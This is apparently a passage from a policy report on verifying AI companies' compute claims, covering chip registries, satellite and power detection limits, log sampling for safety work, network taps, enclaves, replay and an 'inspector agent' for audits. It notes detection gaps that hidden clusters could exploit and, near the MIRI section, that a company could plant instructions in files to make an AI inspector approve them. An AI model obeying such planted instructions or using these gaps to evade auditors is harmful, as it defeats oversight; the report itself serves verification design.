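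Public estimates are much coarser. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figures for 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, and it attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) explains that the sales estimates rely on financial reports and analysts because exact figures are often unavailable. An outsider using such data might notice hundreds of thousands of missing accelerators, but not 13,000.

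These estimates also differ in how they treat leased capacity, which matters when comparing them with a company's declaration. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns each chip to its owner, while Epoch AI's AI Chip Users dataset counts the capacity a developer uses, including what it rents. If these datasets covered the fictional lab, the first would list the 76,000 accelerators it owns and the second would ideally include all 190,000 it uses. An auditor who compared the declared total with the ownership figure would wrongly conclude that the lab had declared too much.

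Usage estimates are vague for companies that run several businesses on the same hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives wide ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, because outsiders can't tell how the parent companies divide their chips between the lab, cloud customers and other AI products. Epoch AI also has no full breakdown of the smaller owners it groups as "Other", and thinks specialised cloud firms are probably the most important of them. The largest of these firms, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active capacity, enough for about 600,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. An omission at a single cloud firm could therefore easily be large enough to matter a great deal to one lab.

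A chip registry would replace these estimates with records. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that governments require chip producers, sellers and resellers to report each transfer, and that manufacturers put a unique identifier on every chip. It describes a secret factory for untraced "ghost chips" as very unlikely because advanced chips are so hard to make. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering chips when they are made and having customs officers seize undeclared ones.

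Such a registry can document a chip's chain of custody, meaning its successive owners, holders and locations from the factory to disposal. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the last holder on record is responsible for a diverted chip. A seller therefore has a strong reason to report the sale, because otherwise it remains responsible for a chip it no longer has.

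The registry needs checking. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues propose that verifiers choose chips at random and confirm their owners and locations at each stage from manufacture to destruction. Unlike in an ordinary site inspection, verifiers would choose from the manufacturer's list instead of the AI company's. Inspections, perhaps with cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake, would support the records, and people with only a few chips could be exempt.

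Suppose the invented lab's suppliers hold a total of one million accelerators, and 20,000 of these serve the lab without appearing in its declaration. By the same arithmetic as for site inspections, if an auditor traced 149 accelerators chosen at random, there would be a 95% chance that the sample included at least one of the 20,000. If the lab had omitted only 2,000, the auditor would need to trace about 1,500. These figures assume that the auditor can connect each chip's user with the lab, which may be the hardest part if the lab has used another company to hide its involvement.

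IFP wants the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces American export controls, to ensure that chip makers know who their customers are and to use this information to maintain a registry. The plan assumes tighter controls on chip-making equipment, so that American companies produce virtually all AI chips. IFP mainly worries about chips reaching untrustworthy buyers, but it expects the registry to help with verification too. The registry would also need to include sales within the United States to help verify the share of computing capacity dedicated to safety.

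Export licences and filings already record quantities and foreign end users, so they could reveal an entire omitted shipment to a site abroad, whether it contained 500 accelerators or 50,000. But they show what a company has shipped over the years, not what remains on site, and the usual record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald note an exception for approved foreign data centres known as Data Center Validated End Users, which must keep such logs and report twice a year. None of these records cover chips that stay in the United States.

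### Electricity, cooling and satellite images

Searching from the outside works best for large sites, because they use a lot of power and have to get rid of the heat. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how these signs are weaker at smaller facilities.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Usual cooling | What it could pass for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Little else with such a small footprint |
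| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample. It missed all four sites below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

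Satellite images can therefore reveal an omission of about 10,000 accelerators if they are all in one place. Counting them would lower the fictional lab's share to 15%. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this detection limit comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

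Aircraft can take more detailed pictures, but these still show only the outside of the building, and the aircraft need permission to fly over it. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise can help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be close to it, so they are of little use in a wider search.

Electricity records show large loads that stay steady day and night, but data centres aren't the only sites with such loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, plus smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. An operator could avoid the electricity company by generating its own power.

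Electricity readings are more useful at a site the auditor already knows about. An AI data centre uses roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI, so if a company declares 50,000 H100s at a site, the meter should read about 70 megawatts when they are all busy. A steady reading of 98 megawatts would suggest another 20,000 chips. But 2,000 undeclared chips would add only 2.8 megawatts, and the auditor probably couldn't distinguish that from an increase caused by hot weather or heavier use of the declared machines.

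For a company audit, the bigger limitation is that the omitted capacity may be in a publicly known building, since commercial landlords advertise their data centres. A satellite image can show that a landlord has a 100-megawatt site, and the meter can show that the site is busy, but neither shows which company's jobs are running inside.

### Lenders, tax offices and employees

Some records are useful because the company had a reason to include everything. A company that borrows against its accelerators wants to show the lender as many as possible. The lender's list of serial numbers could therefore reveal even one server missing from the company's reported total, but only if that server was pledged for the loan.

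Tax records are less precise because they usually give dollar amounts. An American company can deduct the cost of its accelerators from its taxable income, which encourages it to report them. Many states and local governments also tax business equipment and ask owners to declare it by location, but a company saves money on these taxes by declaring less. At $25,000 each, 20,000 accelerators would add $500 million to the owner's equipment, which ought to be noticeable even in a large company's accounts, while a hundred would add $2.5 million and probably go unnoticed. The IRS generally needs a company's consent to show its return to a private auditor, so the access agreement should provide for that consent.

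Renting 20,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each costs about $86 million a quarter. An auditor could look for payments of that size that match no declared lease, including payments through affiliates. Baker and colleagues regard such financial audits as a supplement because a company can forge documents, though forgery is riskier when the people who know about it can report it.

Employees can in principle reveal an omission of any size, but a large one is probably more likely to come out because more people work with the machines. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres. Staff at landlords and equipment suppliers may also know about a cluster.

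An engineer can use a cluster every day without knowing that the company left it out of a report. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's claims in confidence, along with regular meetings with verifiers, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. To check a safety share, the company could show its technical staff the list of declared clusters and ask them to tell the auditor if one is missing. This would cost very little, and it might be the best way to find machines whose paperwork is in another company's name.

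It is hard to say how reliable whistleblowers would be. A company could restrict knowledge of a cluster to a small group of loyal employees, and AI may reduce the number of people needed to run one. A lack of reports therefore wouldn't prove that the total is complete.

### Chips sold before a registry exists

A registry that began tomorrow would cover new chips but not the millions already in use, so an auditor could not use it to check that a lab's opening stock is complete. If the lab had hidden 20,000 accelerators before its first audit, they would be missing from both the opening and the closing figures, and every later balance would appear correct. The auditor can reduce this risk by asking suppliers for records of all deliveries over several years, not just the latest period.

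Scher and Thiergart propose registration, inspections and cameras. These would cover existing chips only once somebody had declared or found them. Baker and colleagues accept that existing chips would be a challenge, but think verifiers could perhaps confirm afterwards who owns many of them and where they are.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a much stricter system. Governments would find existing chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reports, intelligence, power data, inspections of suspicious sites and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together outside a monitored facility. The sites satellites can reliably find are more than 600 times larger than that limit, so the plan depends heavily on documents and people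 to find sites between those sizes.

How much old chips matter depends partly on whether the rules apply within one country or between rivals. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may already be feasible without new technology, because the government can threaten legal action. It could order every chip maker, landlord and AI company to declare its existing stock, with severe penalties for false answers. A company that lied would need its suppliers to lie as well.

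As total computing power grows, old chips also matter less in calculating the share dedicated to safety. If the total grows 2.5 times a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for chip sales, the chips installed when a registry starts will make up 40% of it after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three. Hidden old machines would therefore distort the early audits most. This seems a good reason to start an imperfect registry soon rather than wait until someone has found every chip.

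The argument is much less reassuring between rival states. An agreement might forbid training above a fixed amount of compute, and growth in the rest of the industry doesn't make a hidden cluster harmless. Koopmanschap and Barten note that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, so the same chips could become more dangerous over time. A government also can't order another country's companies to disclose their accounts.

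IFP therefore wants American intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and how they use it. It suggests using satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, human sources and supply-chain accounting, and compares this work to the agencies' tracking of nuclear material in support of the IAEA. Such work could be valuable for a treaty, but it would be poorly suited to checking whether an American company had forgotten to count a lease.

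Counting the chips inside a country's borders wouldn't be enough either, because its companies can rent machines abroad. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips through cloud services in Thailand. A count in China would miss those machines. IFP says that American developers also use large amounts of compute in other countries, so both sides of an agreement would need records of who rents machines abroad.

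### The invented lab's missing lease

The auditor draws up a balance for the 12 months before the audited quarter, since the fictional Example Lab says its fleet didn't change during the quarter. The lab's records, including the earlier corrections, balance exactly. The auditor then recalculates the additions from outside evidence. The auditor uses the chip maker's shipment records to identify the large companies that rent out GPUs, and asks each one to list everything it leases to the lab or to any company the lab controls.

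| | From the lab's records | From outside records |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Additions | 55,000 | 75,000 |
| Leases ended | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Retired | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| Expected closing stock | 190,000 | 210,000 |
| Declared closing stock | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| Unexplained difference | 0 | 20,000 |

One landlord, an invented company called Q, replies that it leases 20,000 accelerators to an affiliate of the lab. The affiliate has used them throughout the quarter to train the lab's next model. The lab argues that it didn't sign the lease, but the claim being audited covers every company the lab controls, so the auditor adds the machines to the total.

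The useful evidence was Q's customer list, which the auditor obtained only by asking about affiliates as well as the lab. The 20,000 accelerators use about 28 megawatts, so their data centre would be easy to see in satellite images, but Q already advertises it on its website, and the images wouldn't have shown who was using the accelerators. The electricity company would have known only that Q was a large customer.

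The invented lab's safety share falls from 15.8% to 14.3% (30,000 of 210,000). If the lab could show that 4,000 of the affiliate's machines had done safety work, the auditor would add them to the safety figure too, and the share would rise to 16.2%, but the lab has no such evidence. Another lease could still be missing if a landlord didn't reply, so the auditor should publish the proportion of the rental market that replied.

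## Confirming that the machines do safety work

The fictional Example Lab reserves 30,000 of its 210,000 accelerators for safety, but nobody has yet checked what ran on them. The safety label is only a setting in the scheduler, so a product team could have used thousands of the machines without moving any servers. The auditor has to find out which jobs ran and then decide whether they were safety work. The second step is harder because much of the research that makes a model safer also makes it more capable.

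### Why the two kinds of research overlap

Training a model to check its own reasoning before it answers might make it give dangerous advice less often, but it might also make the model better at mathematics, which the company can sell. Researchers who study how a model works internally may likewise find a way to make it faster.

Measuring the results doesn't always show whether the machines did safety work. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that some safety benchmarks track general capability so closely that a company can raise its safety score just by building a more capable model. It also describes "safety by association", in which people treat research as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it. An auditor would make the same mistake by counting every job from the safety team as safety work.

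*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests asking whether a piece of research improves safety relative to general capability. Suppose a new training method halves the number of false statements a model makes. If the model's scores in mathematics and coding stay the same, the method passes. If those scores rise as much as they would in a larger model, the case for counting the research as safety work is much weaker. The test is sensible for a finished method but little help with failed experiments, which use a lot of accelerator-hours. For those, the auditor has to ask what the researchers were trying to do.

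### Allocations, logs, approvals and outputs

The records start with the company's decision about who gets machines. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* reports that OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that executives often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or granted too little to validate the research. Mark Chen disputed this and said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of the company's compute. A record of what each team requested and received would let an auditor test both statements.

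An allocation shows only that a team could use the machines. The scheduler's log shows which account started each job, under which project code, on which machines and for how long. A project approval shows what the researchers planned, and outputs such as a saved model, a table of results or a paper show what the work produced. Approvals are much stronger evidence if they predate the job, because a description written after an audit begins can make almost any job sound like safety research.

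The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that lends computing capacity to outside researchers, runs a cluster where these records can be linked. Researchers may use it only for projects that CAIS staff have approved in advance. Work that improves general capabilities is out of scope, even if it improves safety as a result. The lead researcher on a project can initially add up to four collaborators. A job can run for at most 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer one. To keep its access, each project has to report on its research three times a year, around February, June and October. CAIS can suspend anyone who uses the machines for unapproved work. It also asks researchers to acknowledge the cluster in their papers.

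Someone who picked a random job on this cluster could trace it from the account to the lead researcher, the approved project, the latest progress report and perhaps a published paper. The 48-hour limit on jobs doesn't prevent longer training runs, because a researcher can save a partly trained model and continue training it in the next job. But a long run would leave a conspicuous series of linked jobs in the log.

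A frontier company would find this harder to copy. CAIS approves other people's projects and has no product of its own to train on the machines, but a company's executives might approve a "safety" project that helps their next release. Large safety experiments would also need far more than 48 hours. The company could still adopt approval by someone outside the product teams, regular reports, and a rule that a named person must agree to any unusually long job.

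### Sampling the hours

An auditor can't read a quarter's worth of jobs, so the auditor draws a random sample and traces each item in it.

1. Obtain the complete scheduler log, check it against any hash the company published earlier, and match its machine names to the serial numbers in the capacity ledger.
2. Draw accelerator-hours at random from all the hours the ledger assigns to safety, including idle ones.
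3. Find the job that was running in each chosen hour and the person who started it. If an AI agent started it, find the person who gave the agent its task.
4. Ask that person what the job was for before showing them its label.
5. Find the project approval and check that it predates the job.
6. Find the result, or a note that the job failed, and check that the job could have produced it. A two-hour run on one server can't have trained a large model.
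7. Mark the hour as supported only if these records agree.

Randomly sampling accelerator-hours works better than randomly sampling jobs. Suppose a log contains 999 jobs that used 10 accelerator-hours each and one that used 90,000. The large job accounts for 90% of the hours, but a random sample of 50 jobs has only a 5% chance of including it. A random sample of 50 hours would almost certainly include many from that job.

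At the invented Example Lab, the 30,000 safety accelerators offered 64.8 million accelerator-hours over the quarter. The auditor draws 400 of those hours.

| What the auditor found | Hours in the sample | Estimated accelerator-hours | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 232 | 37.58 million | Yes |
| Research with mixed purposes | 48 | 7.78 million | Yes, on a separate line |
| Idle, but open only to safety teams | 40 | 6.48 million | Yes |
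| Product training | 52 | 8.42 million | No |
| No person or project found | 28 | 4.54 million | No |

The records support the lab's claim for 320 of the 400 hours, or 80%. Idle hours count because the claim is about capacity held. Applying the 80% to all the safety machines gives 51.84 million accelerator-hours out of the company's total of 453.6 million, so the invented lab's safety share falls from 14.3% to 11.4%. The total stays the same because the unsupported hours still took place, whatever they were for.

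A sample of this size has a margin of error of about four percentage points on either side of the 80%, which puts the safety share between 10.9% and 12.0%. The choice of what to count affects the share more. Excluding the mixed research would lower it to 9.7%, and also excluding idle machines would lower it to 8.3%. Some of the 28 unexplained hours may have been honest safety work with poor records, and counting all of them would raise the invented lab's share to 12.4%.

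### Publish the research or let auditors judge it

AI Futures Project would require the company to publish what it does with its safety compute. A company that used the machines to improve its models would then pay for the compute while its competitors shared the benefit. The auditor would mainly check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging whether the work was really about safety.

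By default, the company would publish the results of every job and all the code, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to approve further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that the company published any progress in capabilities.

The deterrent is probably weaker than this suggests. Under a legal minimum, the company has to spend the hours on something it will publish, so the compute costs the same whether it goes to safety or to capabilities. The company might still choose capabilities if it could use the findings better than its rivals could, perhaps because they suit its own chips. The proposal also sets no deadline for publication, and in a field that moves this fast, a six-month delay could preserve most of the advantage. Even with publication, a company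 could fill its quota with easy, useless experiments, though outsiders would be able to see that it had.

The group itself worries that publication will make the research less relevant. If the safety team publishes everything, a company may withhold its production code and newest algorithms from the team, which then has to work on older or simplified systems. That would seriously hurt research on some questions. For example, to learn whether a monitor can catch the company's most capable model misbehaving, researchers need that model and the real monitor.

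Redactions reduce the problem, but an auditor who approves one has to judge whether the hidden part contains progress in capabilities, and publication was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary. The more relevant the research is to the company's newest systems, the more often auditors will have to make it. AI Futures Project says it is unsure about the best version of the rule and suggests trying it on a small share of compute first, partly to work out these details.

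It also describes an alternative, which it presents as competitive. Auditors would check that the company used the compute for safety research, then estimate how much the company would gain from using any capability insights in its leading models. The government would adjust the required share based on those gains. For example, if auditors judged that a quarter of the safety compute was in effect advancing capabilities, a 20% minimum would provide only 15% worth of safety research. A regulator who wanted the full 20% would have to raise the minimum to about 27%.

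Researchers could then work on the company's real systems without revealing them. The estimates would be rough, though, because the value of an insight may become clear only months later. Two auditors could classify the same sample of jobs without seeing each other's answers and report how often they disagreed. If they disagreed on 30 jobs out of 100, a safety share stated to one decimal place would be more precise than their classifications could support.

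Publication seems the better rule for research on small or openly available models, where the company has few secrets to lose. For experiments on a company's newest models, classification by auditors is probably less damaging. The two rules could give different figures for the invented lab, whose sample includes 48 mixed hours. If the lab published the work, all 48 would count under the publication rule. Auditors who gave them half credit would put the share at 10.6%.

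### When the auditor can't trust the logs

A determined company could run product training under a safety project code and invent safety results. AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors backed by government enforcement should be enough within one country. Rival governments would want evidence that doesn't depend on each other's records.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues describe six approaches, or layers, for that situation. They intend each layer to be able to verify compliance by itself, so that the others still work if one fails.

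| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the code, data and models they use | Attackers can probably break existing features, and repairing a flaw may mean replacing the chip |
| Network taps | Separate devices record traffic between machines for comparison with declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
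| Power and other physical sensors | Readings show how hard chips worked, while trusted chips re-run samples of declared jobs | Readings are imprecise, so small jobs can escape notice |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report false declarations | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers reveal false declarations | Some people lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence without the other side's cooperation | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

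The scheme covers work that occupies thousands of chips for months, but a safety programme includes many much smaller jobs. The scheme also leaves open how to write rules that achieve what a government wants. A device can show that a lab trained a certain model on certain data, but somebody still has to decide whether that training was safety research. The employees who ran the job can help with that decision more directly than any sensor can.

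Power measurements can help check how many machines are busy, but they may not reveal whether the machines are doing safety work. Suppose 1,000 accelerators together draw 1.4 megawatts when busy and 0.5 when idle. If the logs show half of them idle, the meter should read about 0.95 megawatts, and a reading of 1.3 would suggest that nearly 900 were busy. Baker and colleagues think such readings may also distinguish developing a model from its use by customers. But training a model to be honest could use almost exactly the same power as training it to be entertaining.

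A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. They would make it harder to get the results of a secret job out, though they wouldn't directly stop the job. For a safety audit, a tap at the edge of the safety cluster might be enough. A product model trained there has to leave the cluster at some point, and the auditor could ask about every very large file sent to the product servers.

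Re-running part of a job checks the log more directly. If the company saved its model after 10,000 training steps and again after 10,100, the auditor can repeat those 100 steps with the declared code and data and compare the result with the second saved model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check even smaller pieces. The company's system records the numbers that pass between blocks of a model's layers and gives the customer hashes of them. The customer later picks a block and a few steps, and a secure enclave repeats only that part.

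A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that runs an approved program and signs the result, while hiding the data from anyone outside. Enclaves suit safety tests better than open-ended research, because both sides can agree on the test beforehand. The UK government's AI Security Institute has used such technology in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that the protected mode on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, so it suited small checks better than full training runs. Enclaves also have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the security technology of Intel and AMD.

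A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for an enclave. It proves mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the private data used. The company could prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without handing over the model. *OVIG* (2026) finds current proof systems costly and hard to use at scale for large training runs.

### MIRI's design for rival states

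*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for MIRI, describes a system that combines several of these techniques. The system is designed for an agreement between governments that have the world's best hackers and expect each other to cheat if they can do so unnoticed. Cankaya expects that totals, such as the split between training and inference, would not be enough to catch secret development under such an agreement, so the system gathers evidence about individual jobs.

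Glass splitters copy the traffic on the cables leaving a group of AI servers. Taps turn the copy into hashes and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the company keeps the original data and a list of what it contains. Nobody examines the data at this stage. The verifier can later pick some hashes at random, and the company must put the matching data into a sealed group of computers in its own building.

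This auditing environment has three separate sets of computers. The company's side trusts one set, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. Each set checks the data against the hashes and reruns the declared job. Software then checks whether the job followed the rules, and nothing leaves the room unless all three sets produce the same result. If they find no problem, the verifier may learn only which hashes passed.

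Because the computers can run any program, they could use an AI model to examine what a job is for. Cankaya calls such a program an inspector agent. Hausenloy and Li have built one from Anthropic's Claude that uses measurements such as power and memory use to classify a job as training or inference. Another design limits the inspector to four answers (true, false, unsure or error) so that it can't reveal much about the files it reads. An inspector that could recognise safety research would let the company prove its work without showing its secrets to outsiders. But it would face the same ambiguities as human auditors, and a company could plant instructions in its files for the inspector to approve them.

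Checking a random sample of requests keeps the work manageable. Cankaya takes a published result in which one GPU needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could say with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. Those 100 GPUs would be 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same assurance, if the computation per proof keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in the original experiments. These figures apply to answering requests, not to training.

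### What exists and what is still on paper

Companies could start sampling their job logs now, and some of the technical components already exist. The Frankfurt stock exchange has used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. AI chips with secure enclaves are on sale, and *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that AI companies could adapt them within two or three years to certify which model produced an answer. It notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI currently documents such a service.

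Nobody has built the complete MIRI system. Cankaya says the parts that need more work include the auditing environment, the tap's cross-checks and cheap shielding against hidden radio signals. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya also leaves open whether simple splitters can handle the fastest cables inside a data centre, and calls for a demonstration limited to inference.

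Much of the current engineering supports Plan A, a proposal by AI Futures Project for an international agreement to slow AI development. Amodo Design, a hardware company building prototypes for Plan A, published an assessment of 17 pieces of engineering that the network-tap approach needs. According to *Fides*, an open-source test version of one such tap, Amodo Design graded four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track.

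Some open questions are about the idea of replay itself. A replay can confirm that a program produced an answer, but the verifier still has to recognise whether the program was training a model, and a cheating company could disguise the code. The replay computers might leak the company's methods if the verifier controls them, but if the company controls them, the verifier can't be sure what they ran.

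Plan A's early checks are meant to show that machines run only inference. This would help enforce a minimum share for customers, but it would help much less with safety research, which includes a good deal of training. Amodo Design says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims matter most. The claim that a cluster did safety research would be among the hardest to build verification for.

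### The cost in money and speed

Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At $25,000 per accelerator, the invented lab's 30,000 safety machines would cost $750 million, so their monitoring equipment should cost less than $75 million, and ideally less than $7.5 million. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a separate monitoring processor inside a tamper-evident case. They roughly guess that developers could accept a cost increase of 1 or 2% in ordinary conditions, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% if leaders strongly supported the scheme. They also estimate that chips with built-in monitoring would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older hardware at the frontier, so they are interested in equipment that owners can add to existing machines.

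Lost speed may be a bigger objection than the price of equipment. A computer rounds its results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. To get exactly the same answer twice, a company has to control that order throughout its software, and a single library or custom program can make the results differ. Engineers often speed up software with shortcuts that make results vary. A software update could also break the replay without anyone noticing.

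Cankaya replies that the company needn't slow down if it avoids a few unpredictable operations and records enough detail for others to reproduce the rounding. The record would cover the chip model, the exact version of the AI model, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests processed together. Only that last number keeps changing during inference. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on a model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The AI company Thinking Machines has reportedly accepted a slowdown of about 5% in training to get repeatable results.

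A verifier could also accept a close match instead of an exact one. Statistical checks can already show with high confidence whether a model generated an answer as claimed. But a cheat can hide information in the small differences the verifier allows, and a verifier who sees a large difference still has to work out whether fraud, a software bug or a faulty chip caused it.

These replies are most convincing for a company that serves millions of requests with one stable program. Safety researchers constantly rewrite their code, often for an experiment they will run once, so exact replay would burden them more than it would burden teams that serve customers. An auditor could limit replay to the largest safety jobs and use interviews and sampled records for the rest.

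## Listing the capacity that could be moved to safety work

Some proposals depend on how much more capacity a company could give to safety work next week, which an audit of last quarter's safety share doesn't show. IFP, for example, proposes that a company move compute away from dangerous automated research once the company crosses a threshold. If the company waited until then to look for spare machines, it could spend weeks reading leases and asking suppliers for permission, and then find that the free machines can't hold the model its safety team needs to study.

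The extra safety compute would have to come mostly from machines already in use, because buying more would take too long. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and short-term capacity typically costs it more per unit, according to Tom's Hardware.

AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make companies slow down today with almost no preparation, although preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. That is plausible for a pause, because a company mainly has to stop its training runs. In the group's simplest version of a slowdown, companies may use their compute only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. Using the idle machines for safety work is harder, because someone has to know which ones are suitable.

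Movable capacity is capacity that a company can reassign to safety work within a stated notice period. The period runs from the order to move until the first safety job starts. An inventory of movable capacity records what each machine could do next, unlike the capacity ledger, which records past work.

### Reassigning machines or relocating them

To reassign a machine, the company leaves it in its rack and changes who can use it. The operator saves the current job, clears the machine's memory, installs the safety team's software, copies in the model and data, and runs a test. This can take less than an hour if everything is ready.

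Copying data can take much longer. Over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, a two-terabyte model takes under three minutes to copy, but ten petabytes of experimental data take more than nine days. A company that wants to move machines within a week should keep a copy of large datasets near those machines.

Relocation means moving the machines to another building, which can take weeks or months. One of Nvidia's NVL72 racks holds 72 accelerators, weighs about 1.4 tonnes and needs liquid cooling and roughly 120 kilowatts of power. The new site needs the cooling and power ready before the racks arrive, and some machines may break in transit. If 1,000 accelerators are out of service for six weeks, the company loses about a million accelerator-hours, worth $2 million at $2 an hour.

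Relocated machines also need their own custody records. Someone should list the serial numbers when the machines leave, seal the crates, record who holds them at each stage, and check the numbers again on arrival. Otherwise a company could send older chips than it promised, or keep counting machines at the old site after they leave. Hours in transit should not count toward any safety project.

Relocating hardware makes sense if the safety work needs a more secure building, or if the company is giving the hardware to a government laboratory. In nearly all other cases, it is better to reassign the hardware where it is.

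### What the inventory should contain

The inventory can group identical machines that share a lease, a location and a use. Each group needs 13 entries.

| Field | What the company enters | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Current use | The present job and when it can stop | Some jobs lose weeks of work if they stop early |
| Customer commitments | Promised service levels and penalties | Moving the machines could break a contract |
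| Permitted uses | What the lease allows, including lending | A lease may forbid risky tests or use by outsiders |
| Take-back rights | When and how the supplier can end the lease | A safety project could lose its machines halfway through |
| Chip type and memory | Chip model, chips per server and gigabytes per chip | These determine which AI models fit |
| Network links | Speed between servers and to other sites | Large training jobs need fast links |
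| Software | Installed versions and the work needed to change them | Code for one chip may not run on another |
| Security for model weights | The most sensitive model the site may hold | Thieves could copy the weights, the numbers a model learned in training |
| Export and data limits | Where the machines are, who may use them and which data may go there | A model or dataset may not be allowed to cross a border |
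| Power | The site's limit and any promise to cut consumption | The machines may have to slow down at busy times |
| Notice period | Time from the order to the first safety job | A plan with a seven-day deadline can't use machines that need a month |
| Cost | Rent, lost revenue and set-up | Someone has to pay, and may object |
| Authority | The person who may order the move, and a deputy | A crisis is a bad time to argue about who decides |

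A machine can have enough processing power for a large model but too little memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone. A server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s has 640 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two such servers and a good link between them.

The software entry depends on how the company already runs its jobs. Anthropic has built a layer that distributes jobs across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News. This should make it easier to free one kind of chip by moving its work to another. But a researcher's experimental code may run on only one kind of chip, and rewriting it could take longer than the emergency allows.

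A company may also have promised to cut the electricity its machines use at certain times. In February, Anthropic pledged to reduce its power use during peak demand, although it was still exploring how to handle capacity leased from existing data centres, according to IBTimes UK. If a company plans to meet such a pledge by slowing certain machines, it shouldn't also list them as available to safety researchers at all hours.

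The cost of moving machines to safety work depends heavily on what they were doing before. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers. Each dollar spent on serving brought in nearly $7, so taking those machines away would be very expensive. At least $5.93 billion of the company's compute spending went to training, research and internal use. Moving those machines would delay future products but lose little revenue immediately. Moving machines that Anthropic has to pay for anyway wouldn't add to its rent.

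The person with authority to order capacity moved to safety work shouldn't need the agreement of the product team that loses the machines. If a law requires the move, the regulator should have that person's name and a phone number that someone answers at night.

### When a supplier can take machines back

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX show why the inventory needs to record whether a provider can take capacity back. According to the passage Willison quotes from SpaceX's first public filing, either side could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Under the version in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing from June 2026, they could do this only after an initial three months. SpaceX told investors that it could still reallocate the capacity to its own projects if needed.

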